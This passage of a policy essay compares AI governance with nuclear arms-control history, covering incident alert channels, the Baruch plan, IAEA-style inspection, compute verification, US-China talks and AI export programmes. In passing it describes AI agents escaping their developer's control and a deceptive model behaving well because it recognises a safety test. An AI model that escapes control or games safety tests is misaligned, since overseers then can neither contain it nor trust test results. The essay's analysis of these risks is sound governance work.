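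This is a better precedent for AI escape than deterrence is. The builder and its rival would both be victims of an escape, so they share an interest in prompt warning even if they disagree about who should lead in AI. A warning could also keep the rival from mistaking an escaped agent's cyberattack for an act of war. But warning and deterrence can interfere with each other. If China had threatened to sabotage any American project that became too dangerous, an American official who reported an escape would give Beijing a justification for sabotage.

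### The false report about a Chinese ship

Biddle's main example of AI danger did not involve an escape. According to a CNN report he retells, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model in spring 2026 to write an intelligence report, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

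The headline's claim that AI almost started a war is hard to establish, since an interception might not have led to one. In 1993, long before language models, faulty intelligence led the United States to accuse another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the affair caused lasting resentment in Beijing but no war.

The case is relevant to accident prevention because it resembles the false alarms that the 1971 agreement partly addressed. It also exposes a weakness in the Shenzhen understanding, since a person was already involved. In November 1979, when American warning computers wrongly showed a massive Soviet missile attack, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. Human judgement helps if people have evidence from outside the machine. An alert channel might have let the Americans ask about the cargo, although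 they would have had little reason to believe a denial. If the channel covers only models that malfunction or escape, a mistaken report that a model wrote at an analyst's request might not count as an incident.

### Where accident prevention falls short

The 1971 agreement assumed that the owner of a lost weapon could find it and make it harmless. This is often difficult even with a bomb, but a bomb stays in one place and does not copy itself. An AI developer might shut down its own computers and still not know whether a copy was running elsewhere. When an American bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs, safety devices kept both from exploding. A bomb can't look for ways around its safety devices, but a deceptive model might behave well during a safety test because it recognised the test, leaving engineers with a misleading result.

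Warnings depend on somebody noticing the accident and being willing to admit it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to the outside world for two days, until monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. An escaped AI leaves no radiation for a neighbour to detect, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents had done in July. The Soviet and American armed forces owned the weapons they had agreed to report on, whereas a government may have to learn of an escaped AI from a company, which may delay telling it for fear of lawsuits or a ban.

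An AI alert would also be more useful to a rival than news of a nuclear accident. To help the other side find escaped copies, a government might have to explain how the model works or which security flaws it exploits. The rival could use that information to copy the model or attack the same systems. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust, competition and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles to the system. The two governments could limit what an alert reveals by agreeing beforehand on a short message that gives the signs of an attack and the addresses to block, but not the model's design.

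Past attempts to use US-China channels suggest that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI crisis. Regular test messages and low-level alerts would help to build that habit, and would show whether the people on duty could reach a company's engineers at night. The US-Soviet hotline did not slow the nuclear arms race, and even an AI channel that worked perfectly would not change developers' incentives or, by itself, stop either country from training the next model.

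## Proposals for an atomic agency and arms control for AI

An alert channel lets one government tell another that something has gone wrong, but leaves both free to train whatever AI models they like. Some officials and executives want stronger arrangements, modelled on the IAEA or on the agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. In 1946, governments considered a more radical American proposal to hand the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology to an international body.

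### The plan of 1946

Early that year Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on the control of atomic energy. A board of consultants did most of the work under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Oppenheimer was the board's most influential scientist. The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same plants could supply power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every plant, and national officials would have reasons to mislead them.

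The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do safer work themselves, such as research with small amounts of material. The authority would spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the ones on its territory, the seizure would be obvious, and other powers would have plants nearby and time to respond.

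President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. He also made clear that the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Acheson and Lilienthal had expected a gradual handover too.

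Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet Union objected that Baruch's plan would expose it to foreign inspectors and to punishment by a UN majority friendly to Washington, while the Americans kept their bombs. In July the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any version of the plan.

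Hatz summarises two main lessons that scholars of AI have drawn from this episode. The historian Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, emphasise that governments discussed the plan at all. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led influential people to consider giving up a national monopoly, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. They think the secrecy damaged deliberation within governments as well as trust between them. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND blame the plan's terms, arguing that a rival will not accept a plan that makes another country's lead permanent.

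The lessons are compatible. Zaidi and Dafoe's suggests that officials should have a plan ready before a crisis makes it politically possible, and Boudreaux's suggests that the weaker side must be able to sign it. The second condition would be hard to meet today. Anthropic said in May 2026 that American policy should aim "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" (quoted by Ferguson, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). Beijing would see a treaty that froze frontier training during that lead much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan.

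Although the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international ownership failed, Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, propose reviving its approach for emerging technologies. They admit that this would greatly reduce national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that the technologies may require something on that scale.

### What the IAEA can do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the body Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. It owns no national nuclear plants. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that governments are telling the truth about their nuclear material.

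A government first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Operators keep accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. How often they visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect a diversion within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which would need more enrichment first, it allows a year.

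A serious gap in this system became obvious after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had declared its civilian material and let inspectors see it, while secretly working to enrich uranium elsewhere, including in buildings at a site the inspectors regularly visited. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that widens what a government must declare and where inspectors may go. It covers uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought such a protocol into force.

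The IAEA cannot stop a state from building a bomb. Its board can declare that a government has broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Nonproliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. But the inspectors had already given other governments early evidence that North Korea was hiding plutonium. Proponents of an "IAEA for AI" should expect similar warnings rather than enforcement.

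### Why the superpowers wanted the treaty

The IAEA's right to inspect most countries comes from the Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, while the other members promise not to acquire them and agree to accept safeguards. In return, those members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

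The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and presented identical drafts in 1967. President Kennedy had warned four years earlier that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Each new nuclear state could drag the superpowers into a war or weaken their hold over allies, and Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. The two powers gave up little by signing, because both could keep their arsenals. Other countries have complained ever since that the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have not disarmed as they promised. But nine states have the bomb today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, although alliances and the expense of a weapons programme also helped keep the number down.

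Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see a benefit in collective restraint. An AI treaty would also need to offer something to countries that gave up frontier models. Many of them can now download a model about three months behind the best, so a promise of access to AI would be worth less to them than the promise of reactors was in 1968.

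### What Guterres, Altman and Hassabis meant

Public figures have used the phrase "an IAEA for AI" for different institutions. In June 2023, Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create it. He liked the idea of an expert body with some regulatory powers. The following month, he told the Security Council that the body that sets aviation standards and the one that assesses climate science were also possible models.

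Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had made a narrower and stronger proposal in May 2023, for an international authority over superintelligence projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deploy and secure their models. It would exempt less capable models, and therefore most of the industry, including much of OpenAI's own business at the time.

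Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested in early 2025 that AGI would need three bodies. In the first, researchers from many countries would work together on the last steps toward AGI, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle laboratory. A second, like the IAEA, would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a third, like the UN, would give many countries a say in how people used the results. His proposal is the closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan because it includes shared development as well as inspection.

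AI executives addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that they warned that people could lose control of AI systems and that the systems could fall into the wrong hands. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, they also warned that AI could concentrate power in too few hands, and they asked for international safety standards. Governments would find it easier to agree on standards than on an inspectorate, but without inspectors they would have to trust each company's claim that it met the standards.

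### What the UN has set up

An advisory body that Guterres appointed decided in 2024 not to recommend an AI agency yet. It thought governments might need an institution with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel and a forum for discussion instead of an agency.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in early 2026, on the secretary-general's recommendation. The panel must have one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Its task is to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together to discuss subjects such as safe systems, open-source models and human oversight.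 Guterres said the dialogue would ensure that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect data centres or give companies orders, and Bruun and colleagues describe both as efforts to deal with civilian AI.

The United States stayed away from the dialogue's launch in September 2025. A day earlier, its representatives had told the Security Council that centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments misuse the technology. At the AI summit in Paris that February, the American and British governments had also declined to sign a declaration that China and 61 other states signed. The panel may still be useful to a future agency, because inspectors need an agreed account of which AI abilities are dangerous, and governments that distrust each other's scientists might accept one from an international group.

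The European Union's voluntary code of practice goes further in defining what developers should check. It asks companies with the most capable models to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Most big Western developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had joined. An AI agency that adopted the code as its standard would therefore start without the companies that make the best open-weight models.

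### What an inspector could count

Inspectors of AI would probably start with hardware, the part of the industry that most resembles fissile material. Each thing they could check has its own gap:

| Object | How to check it | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers, location tracking | Smuggled chips and stocks from before the agreement |
| Data centres | Satellite images of buildings, cooling and power lines | Small or disguised sites |
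| Electricity | Meters and grid records | What the computers are doing with it |
| Large training runs | Developers' records, compared with data from the chips | Runs on undeclared chips |
| People | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Staff who stay silent |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H100s would need roughly 50 megawatts, at about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip with its server and cooling. That is as much power as about 40,000 American homes use, and it would be hard to hide. The new American export rule applies at 750 chips, which would use only about one megawatt, comparable to a hospital. An inspector could look for the larger site in satellite pictures but would need a tip or a paper trail to find the smaller one.

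Finding a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save evidence of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would supply records of its training runs. The inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to verify the records.

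The sample can be surprisingly small. If a country has *N* declared chips and uses *k* of them for a forbidden run, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all miss the run is about

(1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

With a million declared chips and 32,000 of them in the run, a sample of 100 chips has about a 96% chance of including at least one that took part. If the developer used 8,000 chips and took four times as long, the chance would fall to 55%, and inspectors would need to sample about 375 chips to reach 95%. But the formula assumes every chip keeps an accurate record and the country has declared them all. If the 32,000 chips are in an undeclared building, no sample of the declared chips will include them. Iraq exploited the same gap in 1991, and inspectors would again need wider rights of access to close it.

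Later work combines several methods so that a cheater would have to evade them all. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines ten methods. Governments can use some, such as satellite imagery and customs data, without the other side's help, while others require access to sites or changes to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six approaches that would check compliance while protecting commercial secrets. They rely on security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested, and that the monitoring would need safeguards against abuse. Their scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

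Inspectors would still be largely unable to detect a better algorithm, which may exist only in a few researchers' heads, or a copy of a finished model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit on a portable drive, and no instrument could detect that drive in a country's millions of offices. Distilling or adapting an existing model may also take too little computing power for inspectors to notice.

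In 1972, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so the first strategic arms agreement limited launchers. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile, and the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. A treaty that limited chips would likewise encourage developers to get more from each chip.

Inspectors may also see too much. Officials acknowledged in 1999 that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on its government, as Iraq had long alleged. An inspector at an AI laboratory could learn things that would save a rival years of research, which explains the interest in devices that confirm whether a developer is obeying a rule without revealing the model. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the devices, and American and Chinese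 engineers would probably need to design and test them together.

### The case for a deal between two powers

A global agency would take years to negotiate, and only the United States and China have several companies near the frontier. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued for starting with those two countries in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). In their view, the superpowers had limited nuclear weapons only after building enormous arsenals, but there was still a chance to act earlier on AI. They proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discuss the danger in person and that scientists from both countries advise them. Countries with advanced AI could later negotiate a framework and create an agency comparable to the IAEA.

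Biden and Xi did meet that November, a few weeks after the article appeared. Since then the two governments have agreed on these points:

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views, without a joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
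| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | People should be involved in major military decisions, by the American account |

The Lima statement was the first in which the two presidents accepted a specific limit on military AI. The limit was probably easy to accept, because neither government had announced any wish to let software launch nuclear weapons. The presidents set up no way to verify compliance, and inspecting each other's nuclear command systems to do so would be extremely intrusive.

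The September announcement mainly committed the two sides to talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

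The understanding reached in Shenzhen is broader than the Lima statement but less clear. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would allow AI to carry out smaller attacks autonomously. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for AI to remain "under human control", without mentioning military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

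"Involved" could also mean very little. During the American war with Iran earlier in 2026, the Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days with the help of AI, or about one every three minutes, although many officers shared the work. Ferguson, who cites the figure, thinks such reports exaggerate AI's importance. Even so, an officer who has a few minutes to approve a target chosen by software is involved in the decision, and an inspector could hardly tell from outside how much the officer thought about it.

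The planned exchange of methods for testing models may be more useful, because each side could learn something without trusting the other's promises. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whose work Hatz also reviews, found that American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China depended on how complex the technology was. Sharing more complex technology required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A list of dangerous abilities to test for would be fairly easy to share, unlike a test that showed exactly how a model could break into a bank.

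### Ferguson's argument for détente

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, a biographer of Kissinger, made the fullest recent case for a bilateral deal. He compared the moment to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. American AI companies had models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which could find serious flaws in widely used software, and Chinese companies had no equivalent. Xi might reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack. Ferguson worries that Xi would respond by taking control of Taiwan's chip factories, perhaps without an invasion. He could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and challenge Washington to resist.

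Ferguson writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits during the Cold War until it had caught up. He thinks China should want limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He argues that the United States also has reasons to want a deal, including that it has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024 and cannot easily afford an arms race. The two countries would use their joint lead to prevent Mythos-level models from spreading, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. He also wants a binding agreement among AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

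The obvious difficulty is that the Soviet Union, though far behind and vulnerable in 1946, responded to the Baruch Plan by choosing to catch up. Ferguson answers that Truman's government showed a restraint that Trump's lacks, so China has less reason than the Soviet Union had to think it can wait safely. That makes Chinese interest in a deal more plausible, but also gives China more reason to doubt that Washington would keep one.

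Events since June partly support him. Xi has repeatedly asked for coordination on AI and Trump has been more reluctant, whereas in 1946 the leading power proposed control and the follower refused. But Xi has not publicly offered to limit Chinese models, so his appeals have so far required no concession from him, and they may be aimed at the chip controls. China has reason to complain about those controls, since new American limits on chips took effect on the day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the restrictions among the tests of a fragile détente.

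The nonproliferation part of Ferguson's plan has held up less well. By October the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity scores that closed models had reached in the spring, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and nobody can withdraw those weights now that they are public. Washington and Beijing could still agree not to publish the next generation, but China would give up more, because open releases have made its models popular abroad, while most leading American companies already keep their best weights private. A joint monopoly would also invite the complaint that other countries make about the Nonproliferation Treaty, that it allows some countries to have the technology and forbids it to the rest.

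### Fear of AI, fear of losing, and money

The superpowers signed their nuclear agreements after seeing Hiroshima and coming close to war over Cuba. Many experts doubt that AI has frightened governments enough to reach similar agreements. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that an AI catastrophe would harm both the United States and China but disagreed about how likely one was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September.

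Kissinger and Allison would reply that waiting for a disaster defeats the purpose. Governments could also begin with dangers that are easier to imagine. The United States and China could agree to keep terrorists from getting AI's help with a pathogen even if they disagree about superintelligence, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed a West German bomb in the 1960s despite their rivalry. Such an agreement would do little to slow the AI race, however, because both countries could keep building stronger models as long as they kept them away from terrorists.

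Arms control for AI may not need perfect verification. Inspectors need to find only the violations large enough to matter, and to find them in time to respond. The 1972 agreement worked without on-site inspections because a dozen hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. A limit on training runs that need tens of thousands of chips could have a similar margin of safety today. The margin would shrink as algorithms improved, so governments would have to keep agreeing on new limits. Even nuclear agreements between experienced partners are hard to renew, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

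The private investment that makes AI harder to halt than the bomb project would also hinder a treaty. Ferguson cites forecasts that the big technology companies will invest up to $9 trillion over five years. A 10% return would require $900 billion in profit a year, and perhaps $2.7 trillion in revenue. A limit on training would threaten the expected returns.

Companies might nevertheless welcome a limit that applied to everyone, because they would find it easier to hold back if their competitors had to do the same. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Altman slowed OpenAI's development too, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But an agreement among American companies alone would not remove Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami,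 where they also have a tariff truce to settle.

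## Atoms for Peace as a template for sharing AI

The Nonproliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. That promise grew out of President Eisenhower's speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953 and the Atoms for Peace programme that followed. Some writers on AI policy want the leading AI countries to make a similar offer, sharing AI's benefits with countries that agree to limit its dangers. The United States and China already offer AI to developing countries, though mainly to win customers and influence.

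### Eisenhower's offer

In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) warned that the knowledge behind atomic weapons would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the main nuclear governments, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Governments could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, the issue that had defeated the Baruch Plan.

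The bank was never created, as Issues in Science and Technology's *The Nuclear Power Bargain* notes. Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's top nuclear official, had doubted that the contributions would be large enough to matter, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*. Oppenheimer thought the link to disarmament was an illusion. During Eisenhower's eight years in office, the American stockpile grew from 1,005 nuclear weapons to more than 20,000.

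The United States had other reasons to share. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* explains that the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer civilian nuclear help, and that American officials feared a propaganda defeat in the developing world if they kept their own technology secret. They also wanted continued access to foreign uranium and some control over how other countries used the reactors they would probably get anyway. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes the peaceful atom as an instrument of American foreign policy.

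### What the United States supplied

In 1954 Congress allowed exports of nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The government opened a school for foreign scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, declassified hundreds of studies and helped friendly countries build small research reactors. It also advertised the program with an exhibit that included a 30-foot-high reactor diagram and drew nearly two million visitors at a New Delhi trade fair in late 1955.

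The United States sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under Atoms for Peace and related programmes, and the Soviet Union exported over 11 tons under a similar scheme, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235. Even at that minimum, the American exports would have contained about 200 of the IAEA's "significant quantities".

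American rules ordinarily required recipients to return used fuel, keep accounts and accept inspection, but American officials enforced these rules loosely, and other suppliers required even less.

### India and Iran

Canada supplied India's Cirus research reactor, and in February 1955 the United States sold India ten tons of heavy water for it. Heavy water slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium, which also makes the reactor a good source of plutonium. Over 1,100 Indian scientists trained at American facilities between 1955 and 1974, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, and an American firm won the contract to draw up blueprints for India's first reprocessing plant. India used plutonium from Cirus in its 1974 test, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion and therefore consistent with its promise of peaceful use.

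American officials had warnings in 1955. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, turned down a standard research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the main safeguards, which he called "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". Washington refused his request. That September the physicist Isidor Rabi told a State Department official that without effective international controls, even India "would go into the weapons business" once it could make plutonium. But American officials never suspected that Bhabha wanted a bomb, and they were anxious to keep India from moving closer to the communist powers.

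The United States also supplied Iran from 1957 until the 1979 revolution ended the two countries' alliance. Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, lists the Tehran Research Reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians can separate plutonium. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly ran reprocessing experiments on material it had irradiated in that reactor.

### Did sharing speed the spread of the bomb?

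Weiss (2003) wrote in *Atoms for Peace* that the question of whether the programme accelerated proliferation had long been settled, and that "the answer is yes". The Arms Control Association's article calls this correct but incomplete, because the programme also produced the IAEA, the idea of safeguards and the expectation that most countries would do without nuclear weapons. According to the article, these controls detected and defeated military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

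Statistical studies also disagree. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In his own research, Kroenig attributes more of the risk to help with enrichment and reprocessing plants.

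Nuclear help may look more harmful than it was, because suppliers do not choose recipients at random. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that governments give nuclear help to strengthen allies, enemies of their enemies and fellow democracies. A country with a dangerous neighbour may therefore attract help and want a bomb for the same reason.

Miller (2017) argues in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Of the more than fifteen countries that have sought the bomb since the mid-1950s, only five already had an energy programme, and only Argentina had a working power reactor. A public programme gives foreign intelligence agencies reactors and scientists to watch. It also gives suppliers leverage, because most power reactors need imported fuel. Miller credits the threat of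 American sanctions with helping to keep Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan from building weapons.

Miller's evidence is less reassuring than his summary of it. In a passage from his longer article, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, he writes that countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year. With so few cases, a difference that large can be real without being statistically significant.

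The two findings are easier to reconcile given what each country received. Fuhrmann counts all kinds of help, including the training and research reactors that made up much of the early programme. Countries learned a great deal from these without becoming very dependent on the supplier. Miller studies power programmes, whose owners must keep buying fuel. So Atoms for Peace was probably most dangerous in its first years, when the United States gave away skills and equipment before it had built the controls.

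### "Chips for Peace"

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed an AI agreement modelled loosely on Eisenhower's programme and the institutions that followed it. O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, wanted the United States and its democratic allies to lead it, with membership open to most states that accepted three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would hold frontier AI developers on its territory to common standards against global catastrophe. Governments would watch the largest users of cloud computing to find these developers, and leave most other AI alone.
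- **Benefit-sharing.** Countries that gained most from AI would help the others. The help could be cheaper access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, training or cash.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members would coordinate export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud computing and dangerous model weights, so that outsiders could not undercut the agreement.

Shared benefits are meant to reward members for accepting regulation, and a member that broke the rules could lose its access to chips and models. Inspectors from a central body and from other members would check compliance, but each government would write and enforce its own laws.

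O'Keefe acknowledges weak points. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A government that regulates private companies strictly might be lenient with its own military projects or with companies it considers vital to national security. He warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received, as Iran kept its reactor. He proposes designing help that is useful to the recipient but loses its value if the recipient defects, though he admits that nobody yet knows how to do this well.

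Hatz and a co-author are more doubtful about the bargain in their two-part study, *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*. Eisenhower's successors could offer reactors and forbid bombs, but AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" level at which to draw the line, and nobody can reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. Competition also makes it hard for a leading country to credibly promise to put safety first. Chip controls could deepen divisions between countries and even provoke an arms race.

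The study suggests "if-then commitments" as an alternative. Developers could continue until tests showed that a model had reached a specified dangerous ability, and would then have to take precautions agreed in advance. A supplier could use such a rule to determine which models were safe to share, but the rule would not help the supplier retrieve a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered after delivery.

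### The American AI Exports Program

The American policy closest to Atoms for Peace is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. It promotes "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies sells foreign buyers the chips, data systems, models, security and applications they need.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios announced several additions (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Under a National Champions Initiative, a buyer's own leading AI companies can supply part of a package. A new World Bank fund and several American agencies would help pay for AI projects. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would create a Tech Corps to help public services use AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology,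 reported that the Tech Corps could send up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years. They might help teachers plan lessons or health offices analyse data.

By July the programme had received 78 applications from companies, three times what officials had expected. David Fogel of the Commerce Department said of the competition with China, "This is a race America has to win," according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the department named the first 33 groups on 16 November. By then the programme was called the American SI Exports Program, following Trump's order on vocabulary. American diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu", and those that buyers choose will get faster export reviews and priority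 referrals for federal financing.

On the same day, the Commerce Department announced new limits on chip sales to foreign data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). So the United States now has versions of O'Keefe's second and third commitments, sharing with partners and denial to rivals, but not the first. In New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He announced work on standards for AI agents, but industry will lead it. Eisenhower, by contrast, put an international agency at the centre of his offer.

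No American official appears to have cited Atoms for Peace as a model for the exports programme, and the White House's account of New Delhi does not mention it. Analysts such as O'Keefe and Hatz draw the parallel. The two programmes are still alike commercially, since both subsidised American exports to keep a rival from becoming the preferred supplier.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft and not merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their point also applies to safety, because a government that offers financing for a sale can ask for something in return but has little reason to expect concessions for a sale that would have gone ahead without its help.

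### China's offers

China also presents itself as a partner for developing countries. It sponsored an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in September 2024, after the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject, and exports digital technology through its Digital Silk Road, according to CSIS's *An Open Door*. Chinese companies' open-weight models are central to its appeal, because a poor country can adapt a free model to its own languages far more cheaply than train one. CSIS also lists drawbacks, including the risk of surveillance and dependence on Chinese systems and workers.

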